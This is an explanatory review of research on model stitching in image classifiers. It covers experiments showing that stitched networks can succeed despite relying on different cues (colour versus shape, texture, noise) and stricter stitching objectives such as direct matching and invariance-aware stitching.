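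Lenc and Vedaldi had seen something similar in 2018, within a single network closely related to AlexNet. Feeding a late layer's output back into an earlier layer, so that some layers processed the picture twice, mostly preserved accuracy, while skipping layers often reduced it. The same study also found an exception to this pattern, since AlexNet's deep layers could not replace the early layers of VGG16.

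Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that networks keep most of a picture's fine detail throughout, so a stitch can recover what an early layer needs. The other, which they call hacking, is that the stitch gives the receiver a representation that is quite unlike its usual one but still leads to the right answer. The stitch might produce a generic set of features for each class.

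The researchers tested the hacking explanation by training a second set of stitches with direct matching. If the original stitches were hacking, their outputs should have been many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's normal representation than those of the directly matched stitches. They were usually further away, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than predicted, and the researchers did not consider the result conclusive. The directly matched stitches also failed to reach high accuracy, even after 30 passes through the data instead of 4. In a third test, the researchers stitched various layers back to the receiver's first layer, so that the output was an image they could look at. The images lost detail as the sender's layer got deeper, but the researchers learned nothing else from them.

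That loss of detail is some evidence against the first explanation, as is Lenc and Vedaldi's attempt to stitch a network's layers back to the input pixels, which left the error above 94%. Neither result is decisive, because a better stitch might have recovered more. Hernandez and colleagues also point out that their finding would be expected if networks gradually discard everything except the picture's class, because the stitch would then only have to pass on which of the ten classes it is.

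Whichever explanation is right, the finding weakens the earlier evidence that layers at the same depth do the same job. Bansal and colleagues found that the tenth layer of one network could replace the tenth layer of another. But if that layer can also replace the other network's third layer, the successful replacement at the tenth doesn't show that the two tenth layers perform the same stage of processing.

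### Large vision models in 2026

The networks in these experiments usually shared a dataset, which might be why they were compatible. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models with less in common. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned to match images with text. All four are transformers. Most of the paper's experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which have 24 layers each, and tested the joined models on satellite photographs of 62 kinds of site, such as ports and airfields.

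The usual training methods did poorly at early layers. With a stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 after layer 2, task-loss matching reached only 25.1% accuracy. Mai and colleagues think the training signal is too weak after passing back through more than 20 frozen layers. Direct matching aligned the two representations closely at the stitch, but the receiver's later layers could magnify the small errors that remained. To fix this, they first trained the stitch to reproduce the receiver's *final* representation of each picture, then continued with task-loss matching. This raised accuracy from 25.1% to 51.7% after layer 2, but only from 68.6% to 71.8% after layer 22.

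A linear classifier on either unmodified model scores much lower than 71.8% (46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2), but this comparison is unfair because the stitch was trained on satellite photographs and the unmodified models were not adapted to them. For a proper baseline, Mai and colleagues made self-stitched models by inserting the same kind of stitch into each model on its own and training it in the same way.

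| Sender → receiver | Accuracy, stitch after layer 14 | Accuracy, stitch after layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 → DINOv2 | 59.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP 2 → SigLIP 2 | 62.0% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → CLIP | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP 2 | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 68.1% | 71.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 65.8% | 64.0% |

Joining two different models usually gave better results than stitching either one to itself. The main exception was CLIP as the sender at late layers, where the joined model did worse than the self-stitched receiver. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP, the weakest model in their tests, discards information that the receiver can't restore. Some of the gains are small. After layer 22, SigLIP 2 → DINOv2 led self-stitched DINOv2 by 37 of the 1,612 test photographs. The results across datasets are more convincing. When DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 were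 joined in both directions at three depths, the joined model beat both baselines in 16 of 18 cases across satellite photographs, butterfly and moth species, and aircraft models. The two exceptions, both on aircraft, fell short by half a point or less.

Most of these results used a stitch with two layers and a nonlinear step between them, which makes success less informative. The more complex stitch hardly mattered after layer 22, where purely linear stitches scored 69.6% and 71.9% in the two directions. After layer 2, a linear stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 reached only 26.1%.

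Mai and colleagues conclude that the models can be reliably stitched together and that doing so combines their strengths. This conclusion differs from, and partly conflicts with, the claim that the models represent pictures in the same way. They note that a stitch that exactly reproduced the receiver's own representation should do no better than the self-stitched receiver. The extra accuracy must therefore come from a difference between the two models.

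Their breakdown of the errors after layer 22 supports the same conclusion. On 313 of the satellite photographs, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right. With SigLIP 2 as the sender, the joined model matched self-stitched SigLIP 2 in being right or wrong on 202 of these photographs. With DINOv2 as the sender, it matched self-stitched DINOv2 on 188. The sender thus had more influence than the receiver on which photographs the joined model got right. On butterflies and moths, where DINOv2 was clearly stronger, the joined models agreed more often with DINOv2 whether it was the sender or the receiver.

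The best evidence for a deeper correspondence comes from a stitch that wasn't trained on any of the test tasks. Mai and colleagues trained it on 1.1 million general images, without labels, to match only the receiver's final representations. They then froze it and trained a linear classifier on the joined model's output for each task. On satellite photographs, accuracy was within a percentage point of that of a stitch trained on those photographs (53.8% against 54.7% from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2, and 50.0% against 50.8% in reverse). On butterflies and moths, the general stitch did as well as the task-trained one or slightly better. They infer that stitching captures "a fundamental alignment" between the two models rather than a mapping that works for one task.

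The result answers part of the cluster argument. A stitch that had only learned where to put one task's clusters would not be expected to work on another. But the test stitched the models after layer 22 of 24, so it used very little of the receiver, and each task had its own new classifier. If enough of the sender's information passed through the stitch and the receiver's last layers, the classifier could learn to use it in whatever form it arrived. The experiment is good evidence that the two models hold much of the same information about pictures, but weaker evidence that they use it in the same way.

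### Networks whose clues nobody knows

The researchers in these studies knew the networks' training data, labels and accuracy, but they did not know beforehand what information each network relied on and had to guess. Mai and colleagues, for example, hypothesize that the gains arise because DINOv2 contributes perceptual structure and SigLIP 2 contributes meaning.

Bansal and colleagues consider the possibility that a network trained on few pictures learns only simple features, such as the presence of sky, while one trained on many learns complex ones, such as a furry ear. They reason that the first network's later layers could not then use the second network's features, so the success of their stitches suggests that the two hadn't diverged in this way. But as in the earlier example of cats and sofas, a stitch can join two networks that rely on different features, as long as both group the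 same pictures together. The joined network's accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal the difference.

To test whether stitching can detect such a difference, researchers have to create it by training networks on data where they control which clues are available. Smith, Mannering and Marcu did this in 2025.

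## Stitching networks known to use different information

Bansal and colleagues argued that stitching is a real test because two networks of the same design with very different internal representations would fail to join. Smith and Marcu (2024) argued in a workshop paper, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, that two models can reach the same conclusion from very different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested Bansal and colleagues' claim by building networks that rely on clues chosen in advance.

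Smith and colleagues count two representations as similar only if they capture the same patterns in the input, which is close to the same-response standard. If one network identifies birds by their song and another by their appearance, their representations count as different even if the networks always give the same answer. Smith and colleagues worry about shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. A comparison that doesn't separate shortcuts from the intended rule would miss the difference that matters most when people use the network.

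### Digits on coloured backgrounds

The experiments start from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues put each digit on a coloured background and gave every digit its own colour, so that all the zeros are on red and all the ones on green. A network can label these pictures from the shape or from the colour. To control which clue a network learned, they trained ResNet-18 networks on four versions of the data:

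| Training set | Picture | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on its own colour | The digit (the colour gives it away) |
| Digit | Digit on a random colour | The digit |
| Colour | Digit on a random colour | The colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | The colour |

The Colour network sees digits but gains nothing from recognising them. The Colour-Only network never sees one during training.

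Smith and colleagues then stitched each network into the Digit network, which had learned to ignore colour. They used the same kind of stitch as Bansal and colleagues and trained it by task-loss matching on the Correlated pictures. They tried five positions, one before each of the four residual blocks and one before the final linear classifier. At every position, every sender gave the joined network a higher accuracy than the Digit network had alone. With the stitch before the first block, the averages over five training runs were:

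| Sender | Sender alone | Stitched into the Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Digit | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Colour | 100% | 99.9% |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | 99.9% |

By the usual reading of a stitching score, a network that classifies by colour is fully compatible with one that classifies by shape.

The Digit row shows that the stitch itself accounts for some of the gain in accuracy. Stitching the Digit network to itself adds no information from another network, yet accuracy rises by 1.7 points. The stitch probably learned to use a clue in the Correlated pictures that the Digit network never used. The fairer baseline is therefore the self-stitched network's 99.5%, which the colour-based senders still beat.

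Researchers have also used stitching to decide which of two representations is better, but here it gives contradictory results. The Colour-Only sender raised the Digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, which suggests that the Colour-Only representation is better. But when Smith and colleagues swapped the roles, the Digit sender raised the Colour-Only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, which suggests the opposite.

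Using a simpler stitch did not reliably distinguish the networks. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the stitch's entries towards zero, and a colour-trained network could still be stitched to a digit-trained one with at least 99.9% accuracy at every position. Stronger penalties made some of these stitches fail, but they also made stitches from the colour-trained network to itself fail.

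Smith and colleagues did find a difference when they estimated the rank of the activations just after the stitch, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Before the second and third blocks, the rank clearly differed between the Digit and Correlated senders, although both had passed the stitching test. The receiver was evidently giving the same answers to two different kinds of input.

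Smith and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this first experiment. The Colour network may still pass on the digit's shape without using it. The stitch could then deliver that shape to the receiver, so the two networks would share the information after all. This is quite likely. When the researchers trained linear probes on an *untrained* ResNet-18, the probes recognised greyscale digits 98% of the time at the first block and 83% of the time just before the classifier. Shape information can presumably also get through a network trained to use colour.

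### Pictures with no digit in them

To rule out a leak, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour with no digits. The sender was a Colour-Only network, and the receiver had learned ordinary greyscale MNIST, on which it scored 99.0%. The joined networks scored 100% at every position.

The pictures contained no shapes, so the stitch could not have passed on any information about shape. It had learned to turn red into a representation that the receiver classifies as a 0, green into a representation that the receiver classifies as a 1, and so on. This result falls short of even the least demanding standard, that the two networks represent the same information, because the sender's representation of a blank coloured square can't encode "shaped like a seven".

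But the sender's training contributed nothing either, since an untrained sender also reached 100% at every position. So did the greyscale network when it served as its own sender. Ten plain colours are so easy to separate that a linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 identified them perfectly at every layer.

One possible objection is that Bansal and colleagues' control with an untrained sender would have caught this. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues ran this control on only one of their many architectures and never made it a condition for using the method. They also think the success of untrained senders strengthens their case, since it shows that the stitch needs only well-separated groups, whatever their source. The reply is fair but limited. The experiment gives strong reason to distrust a stitching score reported without this control, but weaker reason to distrust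 one that has passed it.

### Random noise in place of a sender

The next test does without a sender altogether. For a ResNet-18 receiver, it works as follows:

1. Choose a stitch position and find the size of the representation there. Before the second block, it is 64 grids of 7×7, or 3,136 numbers.
2. Draw ten random vectors of that size, one for each class.
3. Make 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class by adding a little fresh noise to the class's vector.
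4. Train the stitch so that the frozen receiver labels the examples around the first vector "0", those around the second "1", and so on.
5. Measure the accuracy on the test examples.

This noise was fully compatible with the Digit network, although nothing in it corresponds to a picture, a shape or a colour. Its only structure is ten tight groups of examples.

Results were less consistent for VGG19, an older design without residual connections. Noise joined well with VGG19 networks that had learned the Digit or Correlated data, but scores varied widely for those that had learned colour. When the researchers retried the worst case with new starting values for the stitch, scores ranged from 40% to 80%. They suggest that residual connections may make stitching easier, or that a 1×1 convolution may have more difficulty matching VGG19's grids, which have about 21 times as many positions at the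 early stitch point.

### Reading each digit as the next

The label-shift test uses a single network as both sender and receiver. Smith and colleagues trained it on greyscale MNIST, cut it at some layer, and joined the two parts with a stitch. They then trained the stitch on the same pictures with every label moved up by one, so a 7 had to be classified as an 8 and a 9 as a 0.

Stitching worked well at the later layers. The greyscale networks always lost some accuracy at the early layers, while networks trained on plain colours sometimes scored perfectly even before the first block. For one greyscale network, the researchers tried every possible shift and found similar results for all except zero, which leaves the labels unchanged.

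This case is useful because the right answer is known. The two halves come from the same network, so a stitch that changes nothing matches every concept with itself. The experiment shows that the same halves can also be joined by maps that match every concept with the wrong one, as in the earlier example with cats, dogs and trucks. The stitch matched 7 with 8 because of the labels used to train it, and with the normal labels it would have matched 7 with 7. This is also a problem for the ordinary test, because if the labels determine which groups the stitch pairs up, a correct pairing is not a discovery about the networks.

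### ImageNet, birdsong and texture

Smith and colleagues repeated these tests with ResNet-50 networks on harder data. They present the results only as supporting evidence, because nobody knows exactly which clues these networks use. They ran each test once, trained each stitch for 20 passes through the data, and did not tune the settings. Each column corresponds to a stitch position, except the last, which gives the baseline.

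| Sender → receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Linear | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77% | 4.11% | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40% | 19.00% | 25.00% | 46.20% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39% | 58.61% | 61.53% | 65.31% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
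| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61% | 11.23% | 17.60% | 30.26% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |

The usual baseline, the receiver's accuracy on the same test data, would be very low here, since the birdsong network classifies only 6.59% of the photographs correctly, which is below chance for ten classes. Smith and colleagues therefore used the receiver's accuracy on its own task. The one exception was the network trained on Stylized ImageNet, which does better on ordinary ImageNet pictures (60.18%) than on its own (56.18%), and they again used the higher figure. This baseline is stricter, but using it means comparing accuracy on tasks of different difficulty. Telling apart 1,000 clusters of noise is much easier than telling apart 1,000 kinds of object, so a score of 100% against a baseline of 76.13% doesn't mean that noise is a better representation than the network's own.

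The noise result is the most striking of the four. From the third block on, most of a full-sized ImageNet network still has to process the stitch's output, and it sorts random vectors into 1,000 classes almost without error. Smith and colleagues suspect that the first two positions might also have worked with longer training.

Smith and colleagues are inconsistent about which network is the sender in the birdsong pair. In the section on this experiment, they describe stitching the birdsong network to the ImageNet one, but they label the results "10-class ImageNet to Birdsong". The results support the label, because the baseline of 77.98% is the birdsong network's accuracy on its own task, which by their rule makes it the receiver. Every score in the row is also a multiple of 0.2%, which fits a test on 500 photographs (ImageNet's validation set has 50 for each class). So photographs enter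 the ImageNet network, and the birdsong network assigns each kind of photograph to a species of bird.

The joined network beats the baseline only when the stitch comes just before the final classifier. There, as Insulla and colleagues' extreme case showed, the stitch and the receiver's one remaining layer amount to a single linear readout of the sender. The joined network therefore uses almost none of the birdsong network, and its score shows that the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph.

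The last pair is a realistic version of the contrast between shape and colour. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture. Stylized ImageNet changes the pictures so that local texture no longer indicates the class, which pushes networks towards shape. The texture-biased network stitched successfully into the shape-biased one from the third block onwards. The reverse failed everywhere, reaching 49.17% at best. Smith and colleagues put this down to the sender's quality. On the stylized pictures, the shape-biased network's top five guesses include the right class only 78.96% of the time, and the joined network came fairly close to that, at 72.30%. A receiver can't recover distinctions that aren't clear in the sender's representations. If this explanation is correct, the failure, like the success, has little to do with shape and texture.

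Smith and colleagues also found the effect outside classification. They trained one autoencoder on pictures of clothing and another on handwritten digits, then stitched the clothing encoder to the digit decoder. The stitched network drew recognisable digits when given pictures of clothing. They judged these results by eye, so the experiment mainly shows that the problem isn't limited to networks that output labels.

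### Clusters as the explanation

Smith and colleagues think these stitches worked largely because the senders' representations were well clustered, whatever information had produced the clusters. If so, spreading the clusters out should lower the accuracy. They tested this with one greyscale receiver and one Colour-Only receiver, each stitched before its third block. When they raised the noise level from the 0.1 used in the earlier experiments to 0.5, the joined networks scored 99.7% and 99.8%. At 1.0, they scored 96.0% and 96.6%. The greyscale network's own accuracy was 98%, so changing the amount of noise could make random vectors look better or worse than the network's real representation.

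The test confirms that separation affects the score when nothing else varies, but not that separation explains the scores of real networks. A good test of that would be to predict the stitching results of many real pairs from how well each sender separates the classes.

Some independent evidence comes from real networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched networks trained on CIFAR-10 to a network trained on SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. Both tasks have ten classes but otherwise little in common. When they trained the stitch on the sender's task, they could replace the sender's last few layers with the receiver's without losing accuracy. Earlier layers were harder to replace. In plots of the representations, the classes gathered into clusters towards the end of the networks, and Balogh and Jelasity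 proposed that this makes the last layers easy to match.

The two groups agree about the mechanism but draw different conclusions from it. Balogh and Jelasity argue that similarity is meaningful only relative to a property that the joined network should keep. If that property is accuracy, they consider the last layers of two classifiers similar, because both sort inputs into a fixed number of groups. Smith and colleagues consider this kind of similarity misleading because it ignores what the groups contain. The two groups disagree mostly about what "similarity" should mean. Balogh and Jelasity's sense is enough for a researcher who wants to reuse layers, but testing whether two networks share a concept also requires considering what the groups contain.

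Smith and colleagues conclude that not everything can be stitched onto everything. In their own experiments, stitching failed at some layers, and at every position in the pair from Stylized ImageNet to ImageNet. They suggest that the training may not have found a good map, or that the sender may not have separated the classes well enough. They also argue that stitching has little use even as a measure of quality, because one can directly measure a network's accuracy and how well it clusters its inputs.

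They also claim that no meaningful conclusion follows from whether two networks can be stitched, which is stronger than their experiments support. A stitch that passes the control with an untrained sender shows at least that the trained sender has learned to separate the classes, though a probe would usually have shown this with less effort.

### Results that keep to the original method

In the original method, both networks can already do the task, and the stitch learns from the task's normal labels. Most of Smith and colleagues' more dramatic results depart from this. The greyscale receiver was never meant to label blank squares, and the ImageNet receiver had no prior task involving noise, so the stitch had to learn a new assignment of inputs to labels. Bansal and colleagues never proposed this as a test of similarity. Smith and colleagues did it because they had no other way to rule out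 a leak. If the pictures contain the information the receiver uses, the sender might be passing it on, but once that information is removed, the receiver can't do the task unless the stitch learns a new assignment.

Without those experiments, two sets of results remain. The senders trained on colour still stitch into the Digit network on the Correlated pictures, and the texture-biased network still stitches into the shape-biased one on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Both are open to the objection about leaks. A network that prefers texture may also carry a good deal of information about shape. And because colour and digit always matched in the Correlated test pictures, we can't tell from the scores which of the two the joined network was using.

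The new-label experiments are therefore best read as showing how a stitch can succeed, and the original-method experiments as showing that it does succeed between networks that use different information. They don't prove that the mechanism in the new-label experiments explains the original-method results. But it could also explain them, because tight clusters are just as easy to move when the labels are the usual ones.

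Later work strengthens the case without changing the receiver's task. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, marked CIFAR-10 pictures with pixels whose colour reveals the class. A network trained on the marked pictures relied on these pixels so heavily that it did little better than chance on ordinary ones. The receiver was trained on ordinary pictures and did about equally well on both kinds. When a stitch trained on the marked pictures joined the two networks at a deep layer, the joined network's predictions agreed closely with the receiver's. This happened whether the stitch was trained on the correct labels, on the receiver's outputs or by direct matching, so the problem isn't limited to stitches trained on labels.

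Athanasiadis and colleagues also confirmed that a stitch can learn to use a clue that neither network has used. They joined a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the same CIFAR-10 receiver. Neither network had seen the coloured pixels. They trained the stitch on marked pictures, then moved the marks to the wrong classes in the test pictures. Agreement with the receiver was lower than on correctly marked pictures, so the joined network had come to depend on the marks. Accuracy on pictures where all the clues agree would not have revealed this dependence. To prevent it, they fit the stitch on artificial inputs that the sender represents almost exactly as it does the real ones, but that lack the clues the sender ignores.

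## Stricter forms of the stitching test

Networks that rely on the wrong clue, and even random noise, can pass the ordinary stitching test, so two research groups have tried to make it harder to pass by giving the stitch more to match. Balogh and Jelasity compare the activations leaving the stitch with the receiver's own. Athanasiadis and colleagues also compare the activations at later layers, and then change the pictures used to train the stitch. Both groups keep the two networks frozen and the stitch affine.

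### The two objectives as formulas

Let a(x) and b(x) be the sender's and the receiver's representations of a picture x, and let h be the receiver's later layers, so that the joined network with stitch s computes h(s(a(x))). If y is the correct label and L is a measure of error such as cross-entropy, the two ways of training the stitch are:

- task-loss matching: choose s to minimise the average of L(h(s(a(x))), y)
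- direct matching: choose s to minimise the average of ‖s(a(x)) − b(x)‖

The first formula doesn't contain b(x), so the receiver's normal response to the picture doesn't affect the map. When task-loss matching uses the receiver's outputs as targets, h(b(x)) replaces y, and b(x) affects the map only through the final answer. The second formula doesn't contain y, so moving every label up by one, as Smith and colleagues did, can't change a direct match.

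A direct match can be scored in two ways, by measuring the remaining distance between s(a(x)) and b(x) or by running the joined network and measuring its accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity used both in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*.

### Whether a layer matches itself

Balogh and Jelasity began with two checks that a similarity measure should pass. Each layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to the layer at the same depth in another network that differs only in its random initialization. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block to every other. They started each stitch from a direct match fitted on 100 pictures, then trained it with task-loss matching for 30 passes through the data. The table shows the share of layers for which each method picked the correct layer as most similar.

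| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

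Task-loss matching often failed even the first check, although the stitch from a layer to itself started from a map that changed nothing, which was already the right answer. The failure is a little less serious than it looks from the percentages, because many of the competing scores were almost tied. In one ResNet, the last block could be stitched into any of the eight positions with a relative accuracy that rounds to 100%, so small differences decided which position scored highest.

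Direct matching's perfect score within a network is also weak evidence for the method. The map that changes nothing leaves a distance of exactly zero, so the distance version could hardly have failed. Comparing different networks is a harder test. Direct matching does well on ResNets, but no method does well on transformers, where direct matching scored by accuracy barely beats a random choice.

### Activations the receiver never normally sees

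Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task-loss matching succeeds by producing activations unlike any that the receiver's own early layers produce. To test this, they trained a separate detector for each layer. The detector is a full-sized classifier that takes the receiver's activations at that layer as its input. They first trained it to label CIFAR-10 pictures from those activations. They then fine-tuned it to give a low "energy" to activations from CIFAR-like pictures and a high energy to activations from a collection of unrelated images. The energy is

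energy = −log(sum of e^z over all classes)

where z is the detector's raw score for a class, so one high score is enough to make the energy low.

They summarised the results with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random stitched activation has a higher energy than a random real one. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates stitched from real activations completely.

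In the ResNet they examined most closely, stitching any of blocks 3 to 8 into the first position kept at least 97% of the receiver's accuracy. The detector's AUROC was 1.00 in all six cases, so the receiver stayed accurate on activations that the detector could separate perfectly from normal ones. This supports the "hacking" explanation of the late-to-early anomaly, which Hernandez and colleagues had been unable to confirm.

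Stitches between identical layers also produced activations that differed from the real ones. When Balogh and Jelasity stitched block 6 to itself, the AUROC was 0.89. Some values were far below 0.5, which also indicates a difference. When they stitched block 8 into position 7, the AUROC was 0.10, so the detector usually rated the stitched activations as more typical than the real ones. The stitch may have moved pictures closer to the centre of their class than the receiver's own layers would.

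With direct matching, by contrast, the stitched activations looked abnormal only when the joined network's accuracy was low. Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether task-loss matching produced abnormal activations because the grid had to be resized between layers of different resolution. They built a ResNet whose layers all had the same resolution, and the abnormal activations still appeared when task-loss matching joined distant layers. A transformer trained on ImageNet also showed high task-loss similarity between distant layers after only five passes of stitch training.

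Abnormal activations make the joined network's success poor evidence about how the receiver normally works, because the receiver's later layers are handling inputs they would never otherwise receive. The sender may still have the receiver's concepts. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for showing that two representations are *not* similar, when even this lenient method fails to join them. That inference assumes that training would have found a good map if one existed.

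### The case for direct matching

Balogh and Jelasity prefer direct matching as a compromise. It compares the representations themselves, as CKA does, but also produces a joined network whose accuracy they can measure. They ran two further tests that compare a similarity score with the accuracy of linear probes:

- In the sensitivity test, they reduced a representation to fewer and fewer independent directions. A good score should fall along with probe accuracy.
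- In the specificity test, they compared layers at different depths in networks with different random starts. A good score should follow the differences in probe accuracy and ignore the random starts.

They ran both tests on ResNets and transformers trained on three datasets. Direct matching scored by accuracy had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 in the sensitivity test and 0.89 to 0.98 in the specificity test, where 1 means identical order. For CKA, the ranges were 0.63 to 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.99. Direct matching scored by distance was better than the accuracy-scored version at picking out matching layers, but it followed probe accuracy less reliably and showed no significant correlation in the specificity test for ResNets trained on ImageNet.

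These correlations support direct matching as a measure of how much usable information two representations contain. They support it less strongly as a test of shared concepts, because two networks can have equal probe accuracy while relying on different clues. On the marked pictures in the previous section, even direct matching joined networks that relied on different clues.

Direct matching can also be too strict. Suppose the receiver represents a cat picture as (2, 0), and its next layer passes on only the first number. A stitch that produces (2, 3) has an error of 3 under direct matching, although every later layer behaves exactly as it would have for (2, 0).

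### Matching every later layer

Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed an objective between the two extremes, called *functional latent alignment*. It compares the joined network with the receiver at the stitch and at each later layer, up to the last one before the classifier. If b_l(x) is the receiver's normal representation at layer l, and j_l(x) is the joined network's representation at the same layer, the objective is to minimise the average of

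Σ c_l · ‖j_l(x) − b_l(x)‖ / ‖b_l(x)‖

The sum runs from the stitch's position to the penultimate layer. The weights c_l add up to 1 and are equal by default. Dividing by the size of the receiver's representation prevents layers with large activations from dominating. Putting all the weight on the stitch's position gives a form of direct matching. The objective includes neither the final answer nor the correct label.

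In the cat example, there are two layers to compare, the stitch's position and the layer after it. All three stitch outputs below lead to the answer "cat":

| Stitch's output | Error at the stitch | Error at the next layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 3) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (50, −30) | 28.3 | 24 | 26.2 |

Task-loss matching with the correct label doesn't penalise (50, −30), and may even favour it if a larger first number makes the classifier more confident. Functional latent alignment halves the penalty for the harmless difference and keeps most of the penalty for the other difference. The harmless difference is still penalised because the loss includes the comparison at the stitch.

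The first version of the study, from 2025, tested this objective on stitches trained with only some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, to check whether the map also works on classes it was not fitted on. Every method did worse with few classes, but the stitches trained on labels or on the receiver's outputs overfitted more. Functional latent alignment kept the highest similarity across all ten classes when the sender was trained on a different dataset. When both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, it had a clear advantage only if the stitch was trained on a single class. With more classes, direct matching and training on the receiver's outputs did about as well, while training on labels remained worse.

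The 2025 version also returned to stitching across unequal depths. Late layers still fit into early positions under functional latent alignment, which uses no labels, so the pattern does not arise only because the stitch is trained to produce the right label. The pattern emerged gradually as Athanasiadis and colleagues included more of the receiver's later layers in the objective. Even direct matching showed some of it. Within a single network, joining layer 5 to position 3 worked better than joining layer 3 to position 5, though this advantage did not hold for layers further apart.

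This qualifies Balogh and Jelasity's explanation. Task-loss matching produces abnormal activations, but labels aren't the only reason that late layers can replace early ones. A late layer may also keep the information an early position needs, a possibility Hernandez and colleagues considered, while an early layer hasn't yet done the computation that a late position requires. In one comparison, skipping the first five layers of a CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy to 59%, and using the penultimate layer of a network trained on ImageNet lowered it to 60%. Averaging the scores for the two directions largely corrected the problem and accurately identified the matching layers within a network.

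### Agreement instead of accuracy

Most stitching studies score the joined network by its accuracy, which can hide differences between it and the receiver. Two networks that each get 90 of 100 pictures right may disagree on as many as 20. Scoring by accuracy also favors joined networks that outperform the receiver, as many of Mai and colleagues' did.

In the 2026 version of their study, Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore compare the two networks' predicted probabilities picture by picture. If g is the receiver's list of class probabilities and q is the joined network's, their agreement is

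agreement = (g · q) / max(g · g, q · q)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose that the receiver gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the joined network gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both would count as correct for a cat picture, but the agreement is 0.58 / 0.82, or about 0.71. If the joined network were completely certain of "cat", the agreement would be 0.90. Only identical probabilities give a score of 1, so a joined network can't gain by outperforming the receiver.

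Like accuracy, agreement can't separate networks that use different clues if those clues always match in the test pictures. Separating them requires different inputs.

### Inputs that the sender cannot tell apart

The main repair in the 2026 version is *invariance-aware stitching*. It relies on *identically represented inputs*, an idea from earlier research on what networks ignore. For an ordinary picture x, an input x′ belongs to this group if

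‖a(x′) − a(x)‖ / ‖a(x)‖ ≤ ρ

for some small tolerance ρ. The sender's representations of x and x′ are then almost the same, even if the two inputs look nothing alike. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each training picture x, start from random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the sender represents it almost as it represents x.
2. Show the generated input x′ to both networks.
3. Train the stitch to reproduce the *receiver's* response to x′, using direct matching, functional latent alignment or the receiver's outputs.
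4. Measure agreement with the receiver on ordinary test pictures.

If the receiver also responds to x and x′ in the same way, replacing one with the other should leave the stitch as good as before. If the receiver responds to them differently, the stitch learns to map the sender's representation to the wrong response.

Athanasiadis and colleagues illustrate this with two functions of a single number. In a simple case of the same kind, the sender computes |x|, the size of x without its sign, and the receiver computes x itself. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, both give 1, 2 and 3, so the map s(a) = a fits perfectly. But the sender also gives 3 for the input −3, where the receiver gives −3. If −1, −2 and −3 are added to the inputs, the stitch must therefore turn the sender's 3 into both 3 and −3. The best affine map (by squared error) is now the constant 0, which is wrong even for the positive inputs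 that the first map fitted. The first map worked only because the original inputs were all positive, so the sign that the sender discards made no difference.

The same reasoning applies to a sender that recognises cats by a coloured pixel and a receiver that recognises them by shape. An input generated to produce the sender's "cat" representation can be noise with the right pixel added. The receiver does not classify this input as a cat, so the stitch learns to map the sender's "cat" representation to the receiver's response to noise. When the joined network is then given an image of a real cat, its predictions differ from the receiver's.

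Training on correct labels would miss this. The inputs x and x′ have the same label and almost the same representation in the sender, so the stitch's task would barely change. The method works only if the target depends partly on the receiver's own response to x′.

The result also depends on which network is the sender. If the sender computes x and the receiver computes |x|, the sender gives every input a different output, so the generated inputs add nothing and a stitch fitted on positive numbers still passes. The test reveals information that the sender discards but the receiver keeps, so a full comparison has to run it in both directions.

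### Results on shortcuts

Athanasiadis and colleagues first checked the generated inputs by stitching a network to itself, giving the original picture to one half and the generated input to the other. Direct matching was close to perfect throughout, so the two inputs produced nearly identical activations at the stitch, as intended.

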